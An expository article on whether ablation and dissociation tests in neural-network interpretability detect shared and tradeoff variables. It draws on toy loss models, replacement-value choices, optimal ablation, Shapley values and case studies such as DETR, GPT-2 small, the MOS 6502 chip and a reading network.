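# Whether ablation and dissociation tests find the variables that matter most in trained neural networks

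## What ablation and dissociation tests measure

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a large set of adjustable numbers rather than from rules written by a programmer. In an ablation test, a researcher disables part of a trained network, runs it again and measures how its behaviour changes. If the network can no longer translate French, the researcher infers that the part was involved in translating French. In a dissociation test, the researcher measures two or more abilities and looks for damage that removes one but not another. Both methods come from the study of brains and are common in interpretability research, which tries to work out how trained networks produce their outputs. The results are harder to interpret than the procedure suggests, because a part can matter to a network in more than one way.

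### The parts of a network

Training sets the network's adjustable numbers, called weights, which stay fixed afterwards. A neuron is a unit that multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The output is the neuron's activation, which, unlike the weights, changes from one input to the next. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer feed into the next. Transformers, the design behind most current language models, also contain attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another.

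A component is any part of a network that a researcher can intervene on, such as a weight, a neuron, an attention head, or a direction in activation space. If a layer has a thousand neurons, its activations on one input are a thousand numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in an activation space with one axis per neuron. A direction in that space is a weighted mix of neurons, and a set of directions spans a subspace.

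Researchers work with directions because single neurons are often poor units of analysis. Millière and Buckner (2024) explain in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that one neuron commonly encodes information about several concepts, and each concept is spread over many neurons. Switching off one neuron may therefore disturb several concepts slightly without removing any. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) write in *Causal Abstraction* that, in the simplest case, rotating the axes is enough to give directions that each carry one concept, even though no neuron does.

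### From surgery to software

In surgery, ablation means the removal of tissue. According to Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018), in *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, researchers have used it as a method for over two hundred years. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, applied the term to speech recognition programs in a 1975 tutorial. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) reports that he chose it by analogy with similar studies in biology. He argued that engineers may not know how much each part of a complicated system contributes, even when they designed the system themselves. This applies even more to a trained network, since nobody chose its weights one by one. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) used controlled damage to neural tissue as the model for experiments on two artificial networks.

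"Ablation" can also mean leaving a module out of a new network before training, then reporting how much accuracy is lost. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken and colleagues, 2025) separates this practice from damaging a trained network. It studies DETR, a network that finds objects in photographs, draws a box around each and names it. DETR's designers had removed its whole encoder, the stage that refines the image features, before training, and lost only 3.9 percentage points of average precision. From this and similar figures, Hütten and colleagues predicted that the encoder would be the least sensitive of the parts they meant to damage. In the trained network it was the most sensitive, and zeroing half of the weights that feed its attention heads lowered the score for placing boxes by 39 points. The two scores measure different things, so the sizes of the drops can't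 be compared directly, but the predicted ranking was wrong. A network trained without a part can learn to manage without it, which a network damaged after training has had no chance to do. From here on, "ablation" means damage to a network that has already been trained.

### The value put in the component's place

Researchers ablate an activation by replacing it rather than deleting it, because the next layer needs an input. Zero ablation replaces it with zero, mean ablation with the component's average activation over a set of inputs, and resample ablation with the component's activation on another input, usually one drawn at random. Geiger and colleagues also list adding random noise.

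The choice affects the result. Suppose a neuron has activations of 8, 10 and 12 on three inputs, and the next stage multiplies them by 3 to give outputs of 24, 30 and 36.

| What replaces the activation | Outputs on the three inputs | Average size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (intact network) | 24, 30, 36 | – |
| Zero | 0, 0, 0 | 30 |
| The mean, 10 | 30, 30, 30 | 4 |
| The value from one of the other two inputs | varies | 8 |

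The neuron's measured importance is 30, 4 or 8 depending on the ablation method, even though the network is the same each time. Zero ablation removes both the neuron's steady level of about 10 and its variation around that level. Later layers may rely on the steady level, so removing it can cause disruption unrelated to the information the neuron carries. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability methods, says that zeroing often gives noisy results because it can produce disruptions that do not occur naturally in the model. Mean ablation removes only the variation, so it cannot detect whether the network depends on the steady level. If the network depended heavily on a neuron with an activation of 10 on every input, zero ablation would show a large effect, but mean and resample ablation would show none.

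Activation patching is a closely related test, which Millière and Buckner describe in three steps. The researcher first runs a language model on "The capital of France is" and stores its activations. The researcher then runs the model on "The capital of Germany is", and it answers "Berlin". Finally, the researcher repeats the Germany prompt but replaces one component's activation with the stored value from the France prompt. If the answer moves towards "Paris", the component carries information about which country the prompt names, and the model uses that information. The stored value can also come from a different model.

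Patching and resample ablation both insert a value computed on another input, but researchers choose that input differently. In patching, it differs from the first input in one chosen respect, so the researcher can predict how the output should change. In resample ablation, any other input will do, and the researcher records only how much performance drops. Some authors count ablation as a kind of patching. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) states plainly that ablation tests whether a component is necessary for the observed behaviour.

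### An input, an output and a switch

Geiger and colleagues put this more exactly by writing ablation as a claim about a causal model with three variables. X is the input and Y is the output. Z is a switch that stands at 0 when the component works normally and at 1 when the researcher has ablated it. X and Z both act on Y, and neither acts on the other. If f(x) is what the intact network produces, and g(x) is the degraded behaviour that the researcher expects from the loss of some concept, then:

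- with Z = 0, Y = f(x) for every input;
- with Z = 1, Y = g(x) for inputs where the concept matters, and Y = f(x) for all the others.

A researcher who claims to have removed the concept "dog" from a network that captions pictures predicts that captions will be wrong for pictures with dogs and unchanged for the rest. If captions for pictures of boats also get worse, the claim fails. Geiger and colleagues count an erasure as successful only when the network's other behaviours stay the same.

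The switch in this model has two positions, and no variable stands for the concept itself or the values it can take. As Geiger and colleagues observe, an ablation study can therefore show whether a network uses a concept, but not how. The model also requires that other behaviours stay intact. A component that two functions depend on will fail this requirement almost by definition, so a researcher who looks only for components whose removal affects a single behaviour will miss it.

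### Single and double dissociation

A single dissociation is damage that impairs function A and spares function B. Hütten and colleagues produced one in DETR, although they do not use the term. They damaged the cross-attention in DETR's decoder, where the network retrieves image features to place and name objects, by zeroing between 5 and 50 per cent of the relevant weights at random. They repeated each level of damage with 100 random choices of weights. At 50 per cent, the score for placing boxes had fallen by 26 points. The score for naming objects held steady until that level.

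Cross-attention may serve placing more than naming. But placing a box precisely may also just be the more delicate task, or its score the more sensitive measure, in which case damage almost anywhere in the network would show up there first. Hütten and colleagues expected something like this because the placing score responds directly to errors of position. Their other results for DETR are consistent with this explanation, since placing fell more than naming in each case. Ablating half the encoder's attention weights lowered placing by 39 points and naming by 29. Ablating half the query embeddings, the learned numbers from which the decoder starts its search, lowered them by 9 and about 5.

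A double dissociation is the usual remedy. The researcher looks for a second component whose loss impairs B but spares A. If A were merely more fragile than B, any damage that impaired B should also impair A, so the pair of opposite results rules out that explanation. Researchers then infer that A and B rely on at least partly separate mechanisms. Even where the inference is sound, it shows only that each function needs something the other can do without. The two may still share a good deal, and a double dissociation provides no information about what they share.

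### Three senses of "matter"

Suppose a researcher can set a component to any value v and score the network on two functions, giving A(v) and B(v). The component's normal value is v₀, and its ablated value is v₁.

The component's importance for A is the size of the drop from A(v₀) to A(v₁), whatever happens to B. The component is specific to A if A falls and B hardly changes. An ordinary ablation measures importance, and a dissociation test also measures specificity. In DETR, the encoder's attention is highly important but not at all specific, while the decoder's cross-attention is less important but much more specific.

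A component can also matter because changing its value shifts the balance between the two functions, so that over some range of v one score rises as the other falls. Neither of the first two measurements was designed to detect this. The threshold in a household smoke alarm is such a component. The alarm sounds when its smoke reading is above the threshold, which is normally 4.5. Suppose the alarm is tested on five fires, with readings of 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10, and five harmless events such as burnt toast, with readings of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8.

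| Change to the alarm | Fires caught (of 5) | Harmless events left quiet (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None (threshold 4.5) | 4 | 3 |
| Threshold lowered to 2.5 | 5 | 2 |
| Threshold raised to 7.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Threshold set to zero | 5 | 0 |
| Threshold set to its mean, 4.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Reading set to zero | 0 | 5 |
| Reading set to its mean, 5.5 | 5 | 0 |

A shared variable is an internal quantity that two or more functions or objectives depend on. A smoke alarm's threshold is a shared variable because catching fires and staying quiet both depend on it. It is also a tradeoff variable, meaning that changing it improves one objective and worsens another. Dust on the sensor is a shared variable but not a tradeoff variable. It blurs the readings, so the alarm misses more fires and also sounds more often for toast, and cleaning the sensor helps with both problems.

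The lower rows of the table show the results of ablating the threshold and the reading. Mean ablation of the threshold has no effect, because the threshold is the same in every test. Zeroing the threshold makes the alarm sound in every test, so it catches every fire but never stays quiet. Zeroing the reading keeps the alarm silent in every test, so it misses every fire. The alarm uses a single comparison both to catch fires and to keep quiet, yet these two zero ablations form a double dissociation. The standard inference would be that each job has its own mechanism. Replacing the reading with its mean instead of zero also reverses which job the sensor appears to do. This toy example proves only that the inference can fail, and how often it fails in trained networks is an empirical question.

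Ablation is still useful on the alarm. Someone who set the threshold to zero and saw the two scores move in opposite directions would have a good clue that the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. But they would know the alarm at only two settings, one of them absurd, and would have to test the values in between to learn that the trade is gradual. The fact that two functions use the same threshold concerns the steps of the computation. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) treat those steps, in both brains and artificial networks, as a separate level of analysis from the physical parts that carry them out, and they place causal manipulation among the methods for finding the parts.

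In a large network, nobody knows beforehand which variables play the role of the threshold, or whether any do. Ablation might find them, because removing a component that two functions depend on should disrupt both, which would identify it as important for each. But a test for specificity will tend to discard such a component, and the replacement value may be close to the original, so that ablation changes little. Redundancy and self-repair can also hide a component's importance. It is therefore unclear whether experiments designed to find components that are necessary for a network's performance, or that serve only one function, also find the variables that set the balance between its objectives.

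## What removal can and cannot show in theory

Training lowers a loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs get worse. When a network has two objectives, A and B, engineers commonly give each its own loss and train on the weighted sum w_A L_A + w_B L_B, where the positive numbers w_A and w_B determine how much each objective counts. Training on this sum can make the variable that sets the balance between A and B look unimportant.

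### A network with one compromise

Suppose a network receives two inputs, x and y, each of which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. It has three components, with values a, b and s. The two objectives count equally, and their losses are:

- L_A = (1 − s)² + (x − a)²
- L_B = s² + (y − b)²

Training can make a equal x and b equal y, which brings the second term of each loss to zero. The first terms conflict, because L_A is lowest at s = 1 and L_B is lowest at s = 0. The sum of the two losses is smallest at s = 0.5, where each loss is 0.25 and the total is 0.5.

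| Ablation | Change in L_A | Change in L_B | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a set to zero (also its mean) | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| b set to zero (also its mean) | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| s set to zero | +0.75 | −0.25 | +0.5 |
| s set to its mean, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who ranks the components by how much removing each one worsens the total will put s last. Under mean or resample ablation, s will seem to do nothing because it is constant, like the smoke alarm's threshold. Yet s is the only one of the three that can improve A while making B worse, or the reverse. Raising s from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers L_A by 0.09 and raises L_B by 0.11, whereas moving a away from x makes A worse without improving B.

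### Why the gradients cancel

The gradient of a loss with respect to a weight is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight increases. At a minimum of the weighted sum, no small change to any weight θ can lower the total, so for every weight

w_A ∂L_A/∂θ + w_B ∂L_B/∂θ = 0.

If only A depends on θ, then B's gradient is zero, so A's must be zero too. If both losses depend on θ, their gradients can be arbitrarily large, as long as they have opposite signs and equal size after weighting. At s = 0.5, the gradient of L_A is −1 and that of L_B is +1. All the gradients for a and b are zero.

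*Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2018) states the same split as two conditions that any optimum must meet. Each task's gradient is zero on the weights that belong only to that task, and some weighted average of the tasks' gradients is zero on the shared weights. A network that meets both conditions is Pareto stationary, meaning that, to a first approximation, no small step improves every task at once. Jung, Kang and Han (2026), in *Deconstructing Multi-Task Active Learning*, prove a version for a single training example. If two tasks' gradients on that example point in opposite directions, some weighted average of them is zero, and no small step lowers both losses there. The paper adds that balancing the gradients over the whole data set is a stronger condition than balancing them on one example.

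Researchers ablate whole neurons more often than single weights, but the cancellation carries over. Take a neuron with activation h that feeds later units through outgoing weights v₁, v₂ and so on. Multiply its output by a gate g, which is 1 in the intact network and 0 when a researcher has zeroed the neuron. Each later unit then receives v_j × g × h, so turning g down by one per cent has the same effect as shrinking every outgoing weight by one per cent. At g = 1 this gives

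∂L/∂g = v₁ ∂L/∂v₁ + v₂ ∂L/∂v₂ + …

At the minimum of the total loss, every term on the right is zero, so the gate's gradient is zero too. The same identity holds for L_A and L_B separately, but their terms need not be zero at that point. If s comes from a neuron with a constant activation of 1 and an outgoing weight of 0.5, the gate's gradient is −0.5 for A and +0.5 for B.

In *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019), Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues derived the matching identity for the weights that feed a neuron. They were removing neurons to make networks smaller and faster, and used gradients to estimate each neuron's importance without testing every removal. They saw the cancellation in practice when they summed weight times gradient over a large group of weights and the resulting score had a very low correlation with the damage that removal caused. They attribute this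 to average gradients tending to zero as training converges.

This method squares the score on each small batch before averaging over batches, so positive and negative scores don't cancel. Suppose half of the batches carry only L_A and the other half only L_B. The gradient for s is then −1 on one half and +1 on the other, so its average is 0 but its average square is 1. The gradient for a is 0 on every batch, because a already copies x perfectly, so s would rank first by squared score. But the score would also be high for any weight whose gradient varies between batches for an unrelated reason. To find out whether the variation follows the two objectives, a researcher has to compute the gradients of L_A and L_B separately and keep their signs.

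Large models do have opposed gradients. In *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution*, Hoang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) further trained language models on eight languages, treating each language as an objective. In Meta-Llama-3-8B, the gradients of two languages frequently pointed in opposing directions. In Qwen3-8B-Base, they mostly agreed, with occasional sharp conflicts. The conflicts clustered in certain layers, often the early or late ones. Because Hoang and colleagues measured the gradients during training, their results show that objectives pull the same weights in opposite directions, but not that these pulls had come into balance.

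### When the cancellation is incomplete

Cancellation is exact only if the network is at a minimum of the weighted sum and the researcher scores it on the data that defined the sum. In practice, at least one of these conditions usually fails.

Weight decay, which is common in training, penalises large weights by adding λ/2 times the sum of their squares to the loss. At the new minimum, the weighted gradients for a weight θ add up to −λθ instead of zero. The gate's gradient then equals −λ times the sum of the squared outgoing weights. If λ is 0.1 and the penalty applies to s, then s settles at about 0.488, with gradients of −1.02 for A and +0.98 for B. The remainder, about −0.05, is tiny compared with either gradient. Stopping early can leave a much larger remainder. If training ended at s = 0.4, the gradients would be −1.2 and +0.8, and s would have a visible first-order effect on the total.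 Measuring the gradients on new data can have the same result. *MoreauPruner* (2024) notes that researchers pruning large language models usually score the weights on text from outside the training data, where the gradient of the total is not zero.

Ablation also differs from a gradient because it moves a component all the way to its replacement value. *Taxonomy of Saliency Metrics for Channel Pruning* (2019) gives the standard approximation for the change in loss when a researcher removes a weight w:

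−w × dL/dw + (w²/2) × d²L/dw²

The first term is the slope and the second is the curvature, or how sharply the loss bends. *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning* (2025) drops the slope on the grounds that it is about zero in a large trained network. The approximation is exact for s because the losses are quadratic.

| Effect of zeroing s | L_A | L_B | Total |
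|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Curvature | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.5 |
| Actual change | +0.75 | −0.25 | +0.5 |

The damage to the total therefore comes entirely from curvature, because the opposing slopes of L_A and L_B cancel. If L_A were 1 − s and L_B were s, there would be no curvature, and the total would be 1 for every value of s. Zeroing s would then shift half a point of loss from B to A without changing the total.

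The problem is worse when many neurons contribute to each variable. Suppose ten neurons each contribute 0.05 to s, and another ten each contribute a tenth of a. Zeroing one of the neurons that contribute to a raises both L_A and the total loss by 0.01. Zeroing one of the neurons that contribute to s raises L_A by 0.0525 and lowers L_B by 0.0475, so the total rises by only 0.005. The s neuron therefore matters half as much as the a neuron when measured by the total, but about five times as much when measured by L_A alone. A researcher who already has the ablation results can recover much of the information lost in the total just by reporting the losses separately.

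### Fixed settings and switches

So far s has been a fixed setting. Now suppose the inputs come in two equally common kinds, A and B, which the network can tell apart. Only L_A counts on A inputs, and only L_B counts on B inputs. Training can then make s equal to 1 on A inputs and 0 on B inputs, which brings both losses to zero. The value of s still controls which loss the network keeps low, but it now switches with the input.

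| Test | s fixed at 0.5: A, B | s as a switch: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of each loss | −1, +1 | 0, 0 |
| Change on zero ablation | +0.75, −0.25 | +1, 0 |
| Change on mean ablation | 0, 0 | +0.25, +0.25 |
| Average change on resample ablation | 0, 0 | +0.5, +0.5 |

Mean ablation detects the switch but not the setting, because only the switch varies. Separate gradients detect the setting but not the switch, because once s can take its best value in each context, the gradient of each loss with respect to s is zero and the two no longer oppose each other. Zero ablation of the switch hurts A but not B, which makes the switch look like a component that serves only A.

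Mean ablation finds the switch only if the researcher averages over both kinds of input. On A inputs alone, s is always 1, so replacing it with its mean changes nothing. A researcher who tests A with means from A inputs and B with means from B inputs will find no effect in either test. This could easily happen, because researchers ordinarily take the mean within the task. Similarly, a neuron that varies widely in general may hardly change on the inputs a researcher happens to use, which makes it effectively a fixed setting for that experiment. To find a setting, the researcher has to change it to new values and score A and B separately.

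### Optimal ablation

Some of the disagreement between results obtained with different replacement values comes from a flaw that researchers can largely correct. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two effects of overwriting an activation. Deletion removes the information that the component carried about the current input, and spoofing puts false information in its place. With spoofing, the network may process the input as if it were a different one, or its later layers may receive a combination of activations that never occurred in training.

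Suppose a network chooses between two labels and relies entirely on one component. Without that component's information, it should give each label a probability of one half. If a researcher instead inserts the component's activation from an input with the other label, the network will be certain of the wrong answer. The loss is far higher than when the information is removed, even though the component's contribution to the intact network is the same.

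Optimal ablation replaces a component's activation with the same constant on every input of a task, chosen to keep the network's predictions as close as possible, on average, to those of the intact network. Li and Janson prove that no other replacement that ignores the input can give a smaller average gap. A random replacement amounts to drawing a constant from some distribution, and the average over many constants can't be better than the best of them. Zero, mean and resample ablation all ignore the current input, so any damage they cause beyond that of optimal ablation must come from spoofing.

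In practice the extra damage is large. Li and Janson tested GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which it completes with "John". They ablated each attention head and each block of ordinary neurons. For the median component, the gap under optimal ablation was 11.1 per cent of the gap under zero ablation, 33 per cent of the gap under mean ablation and 17.7 per cent of the gap under resample ablation. On this task, then, most of what the older methods measured was disruption. Optimal ablation reduces spoofing but may not eliminate it, since every constant might carry some false information. Li and Janson also search for the best constant by gradient descent, which may not find it exactly.

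Optimal ablation doesn't help with fixed settings. If a component such as s has the same value on every input, optimal ablation can replace it with that same value, which leaves the network unchanged. The measured importance of s is therefore exactly zero, lower than under zero ablation, which did change the network.

Scoring against the correct answers instead of the network's original predictions would expose s. A search for the constant that gives the lowest L_A would return s = 1, reducing L_A from 0.25 to 0, while a search on L_B would return s = 0. Ablating s would therefore improve whichever loss the researcher was scoring. Li and Janson avoid scoring against correct answers partly because of cases like this. A network may perform worse on one task in order to do better on other inputs, and a search for the parts that do best on the task could then leave out the mechanisms behind the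 compromise. That is a good reason if the aim is to explain the network's behaviour on one task, but for someone looking for tradeoff variables, an ablation that improves the score is worth investigating.

### What a dissociation test discards

Suppose the network also has a component c that carries x to a and y to b. Zeroing c sets both a and b to zero, so each loss rises by 1. Zeroing any other component does less damage.

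A researcher running a dissociation test sets a threshold, say a rise of 0.5, and ablates each component in turn. Let D_A be the set of components whose removal raises L_A by at least that much, and D_B the corresponding set for L_B. The researcher classifies components in D_A but not D_B as specific to A, and those in D_B but not D_A as specific to B. This rule excludes every component in both sets, including c, however large its effects, and more data or a better ablation method won't change that. If the researcher then reports that A and B use separate components, the selection rule guaranteed that result.

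How s is classified depends on the value it is set to and the rule used. Setting s to zero raises L_A by 0.75 and lowers L_B by 0.25, so the rule above puts it on the list for A. Setting s to 1 instead would lower L_A by 0.25 and raise L_B by 0.75, which would put it on the list for B. A stricter rule, which requires the other loss to stay nearly constant, would exclude s. None of these outcomes identifies s as a variable that trades A against B. A researcher studying shared variables should report the changes in both losses for every component, including components that affect both losses and those whose removal lowers one.

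The intersection can be large in real networks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares the circuits of different tasks in language models, where a circuit is a small set of components and connections that accounts for one behaviour. At the level of whole components, the circuits overlapped heavily and consisted largely of the same blocks of neurons. Ablating the components that recurred across examples of a task hurt accuracy more than ablating a random set of the same size, so these components were important even though they were not specific to the task. At the level of individual neurons, the circuits were specific to their tasks but varied from one example of a task to the next. A coarse dissociation test on such a model would discard much of what matters, and the amount would depend on the size of the units that the researcher chose to ablate.

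### Redundancy

Ablation can also miss a component because another one does the same job. Suppose a network scores 1 if at least one of two units is working and 0 otherwise. Removing either unit alone leaves the score at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. A researcher who tests components one at a time will conclude that neither matters.

Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when two or more causes are each enough to produce it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies their work on causation to interpretability and describes how overdetermination could arise in a network. Two neurons might each be enough to push a third close to its maximum activation, so that the second adds almost nothing to the first. Removing one neuron at a time would then reveal neither. Mueller distinguishes this from preemption, where one component produces the effect and suppresses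 a backup that takes over if the first one fails. Removing single components can reveal the main component if the backup doesn't compensate fully, but it can't reveal the backup unless the main component has already been disabled.

Researchers have documented backups in language models, but when Mueller wrote, he had found no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large one. When several components contribute to the same effect, their contributions usually add up, so each removal causes some measurable loss. The size of the problem is therefore uncertain. Still, Mueller argues that the speed of a search doesn't justify missing a few causes, because if networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, the missing components won't be a random sample and the resulting picture of the network will be biased. A variable that many functions rely on might be stored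 more redundantly, although neither Mueller's argument nor the toy example can establish that.

Mueller suggests adding components as well as removing them. In the example, a researcher could start with both units off and switch on one. Switching on either unit would raise the score from 0 to 1.

Ablation can also miss a component that has no duplicate, because dependence doesn't always pass along a chain. Removing an early component may leave the output unchanged even though it affects a later component on which the output depends. For example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking saved the hiker, but the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. In Pythia 70M, a small language model, earlier researchers had found a circuit for continuing numbered lists. One of its features promoted the next item in a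 sequence, but the circuit did not show where that feature got its information. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's activation as the target and found a chain of earlier features that detected particular numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences. The first search had missed them because it measured only effects on the final output.

### Shapley values

Removing components one at a time tests each of them with all the others intact. Calculating Shapley values, a method from game theory, also involves testing each component with some or all of the others removed. Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016) describe how to apply this method to brain damage in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*. They argue that, strictly speaking, correct inferences about causal contributions require data on every combination of intact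 and damaged regions.

Let v(S) be the network's performance when only the components in the set S are working. Imagine starting with all n components off and switching them on one by one, in some order R. Let S_i(R) be the set of components that are already on when component i's turn comes. The Shapley value of i is its average contribution over all n! possible orders:

φ_i = (1/n!) × Σ_R [ v(S_i(R) ∪ {i}) − v(S_i(R)) ]

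Two interchangeable units can be added in two orders. In each order, the first unit adds 1 and the second adds 0, so each unit's average contribution, its Shapley value, is one half. This is a fairer result than the two zeros from single removals, but it doesn't show that the units are redundant, because pairs that aren't redundant can have the same values.

| How the two units work | Cost of removing one | Cost of removing both | Shapley value of each |
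|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Each contributes half | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| Both are necessary | 1 | 1 | ½ |

To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to look at the single and joint removals behind the average.

The larger difficulty is the number of experiments. Calculating Shapley values exactly requires measuring performance for all 2ⁿ combinations of elements. Zavaglia and colleagues divided each side of the brain into eight regions, which gives 256 combinations per side, but they had only 77 patients with left-side damage and 72 with right-side damage. They trained a statistical model on those patients to predict the missing scores. In an artificial network, researchers can test any combination directly, but Li and Janson count 156 attention heads and blocks of neurons in GPT-2 small, so testing every combination would take about 9 × 10⁴⁶ runs. The usual alternative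 is to sample orders of removal at random and average each element's contribution, which gives an unbiased estimate. A thousand sampled orders would still need up to about 156,000 runs, each over a whole set of test inputs. Zavaglia and colleagues consider sampling suitable for up to about 100 elements, far fewer than the number of neurons in a language model.

A component's effects on different objectives can still cancel when it is scored by Shapley value. In the network with a, b and s, each component contributes the same amount regardless of which others are on, so its Shapley value equals the cost of removing it alone. With zero ablation and the total loss as the score, a and b get 1 and s gets 0.5. With mean ablation, s gets 0. If the researcher scores A and B separately under zero ablation, s gets 0.75 for A and −0.25 for B, which shows that it helps A and hurts B. Removing s alone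 and scoring A and B separately would show the same thing.

### More than one correct explanation

Even a researcher who could test every combination might not find a single explanation of the network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation can meet the standard criteria for a good mechanistic explanation, or several can. They use the statistical term "identifiable" for the case where exactly one does. They trained networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations and check each one.

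One network that Méloux and colleagues studied had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, a function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They ran every possible circuit within the network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret the neurons of each perfect circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's variables when the researchers changed the neurons' values. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

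As the width of the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had just one. Méloux and colleagues also trained networks on between one and six logic gates at once, and the number of explanations fell significantly up to four gates. They had expected this because training on more tasks leaves less room for alternatives. The result is mildly good news for the study of shared variables, since a network with several objectives may have fewer competing explanations than a network with one.

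The remaining ambiguity makes it hard to define what A and B share. Suppose components 1 and 2 form a perfect circuit for A, components 3 and 4 form another, and B needs components 3 and 5. A researcher who finds the first circuit for A will report that A and B share nothing, while one who finds the second will report that they share component 3, even though both circuits pass the test. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a network of a few neurons is very different from a language model, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why it would. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

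They also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. If its purpose is to predict and control a network, several explanations may serve equally well. Much of the question about tradeoff variables can be framed in terms of prediction and control. Suppose s is the sum of two neurons' activations, 0.3 and 0.2. A researcher can shift the balance between A and B by changing either neuron, and can confirm this by measuring both losses at several values. This would not mean that the chosen neuron alone determines s, because changing the other by the same amount has the same effect.

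## Tests on systems whose workings are known

Researchers can check an ablation test by running it on a system they already understand. If the test indicates a division of labour that the system doesn't have, or misses one that it does have, either the test or its interpretation is at fault. Researchers have tried this on a computer chip, small trained networks and a simulated nerve cord, with mixed results.

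### Removing transistors from a microprocessor

The MOS 6502 is an early microprocessor that ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a nearly identical version ran Atari's video game console. Engineers know how its 3,510 transistors, which are electrical switches, form logic gates, how the gates form adders and memory registers, and how these carry out a program. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to an accurate simulation of the chip to see whether the methods would lead to the same account.

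One of Jonas and Kording's methods was ablation. They removed one transistor at a time and checked only whether each of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 kept all three games from starting. Removing some of the other transistors kept only one game from starting.

If removing a transistor stops only Donkey Kong, the usual inference is that the transistor is specific to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors implement simple functions, such as addition, that any program can use. Suppose Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that adds numbers large enough to need the adder's highest digit. Removing a transistor from that part of the adder would then stop only Donkey Kong, but a fourth game might need the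 same transistor. The measurement would be correct, but it would not justify concluding that the transistor is specific to Donkey Kong.

Donkey Kong differs from Pitfall in its program, which the processor reads from memory. Jonas and Kording removed transistors but not the program, so no set of transistors they found could have explained the difference between the games. A trained network, by contrast, stores what it has learned about each task in its weights and may well have components that serve only one task. The chip experiment therefore shows that a dissociation can appear without specialised parts, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens in trained networks.

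The 1,560 transistors whose removal stopped every game are more relevant to the question of shared variables. Ablation found them, although a test for specificity would have excluded them. But a score with only two values can't distinguish a transistor in the adder from one in a register. It also couldn't have revealed a tradeoff, because all three games already worked on the intact chip, so no removal could have improved one at the expense of another.

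Jonas and Kording raise two objections to their own experiment, one about the choice of behaviours and one about the choice of parts. Starting a game uses many of the chip's functions at once. They write that the lesions could have been more meaningful if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation, but they doubt that neuroscientists can find behaviours that need only one aspect of the brain. Researchers can give an artificial network any input they like, so in this respect ablation is more promising in networks than in brains. Jonas and Kording also accept that removing a larger part, such as the console's whole graphics chip, might roughly separate functions. They reply that locating a function is only a first step towards knowing how it works.

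### Opposite deficits in a reading network

A network trained on a task is a fairer test than a general-purpose chip. In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) damaged a network that he and Tim Shallice had built to pronounce words by way of their meaning. The network had no separate mechanisms for concrete and abstract words, which many theorists had proposed to explain why some patients with brain damage read concrete words much better than abstract ones and others show the reverse.

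The network first passed a word's spelling through a hidden layer to a layer of meaning units. These then exchanged signals with "clean-up" units, which moved an imprecise pattern towards the meaning of a known word over several steps. A network that settles into stable patterns in this way is called an attractor network. Concrete words had more active meaning features than abstract words, but both kinds of word passed through the same layers.

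Damage to the connections from spelling to the hidden layer mainly impaired abstract words, and damage to the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units mainly impaired concrete words. The richer meanings of concrete words can explain both results. They give the clean-up units more information, so these units can often repair a concrete word after damage earlier in the chain. Concrete words therefore come to depend more on this repair and are more impaired when it fails.

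The two pathways are separate parts with separate jobs, so a defender of double dissociation could fairly say that the test detected something true about the network. But the jobs were to get from spelling to meaning and to tidy up the result, whereas the standard inference would have named them as reading abstract words and reading concrete words. Random damage to either pathway could also produce either deficit, so comparing two individual lesions could have shown a double dissociation within a single pathway. Plaut therefore raises concerns about drawing conclusions from single patients.

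Network size matters too. Some connectionist researchers, who model the mind with networks of this kind, hold that valid double dissociations don't arise in fully distributed networks, and that apparent exceptions need a special explanation. Random lesions do produce fewer exceptions as networks grow. Suppose half of a pathway's connections happen to matter slightly more for concrete words and half slightly more for abstract words, and a lesion removes half of all the connections at random. With four connections, one lesion in three removes connections of only one kind. With 40, about one in 69 billion does.

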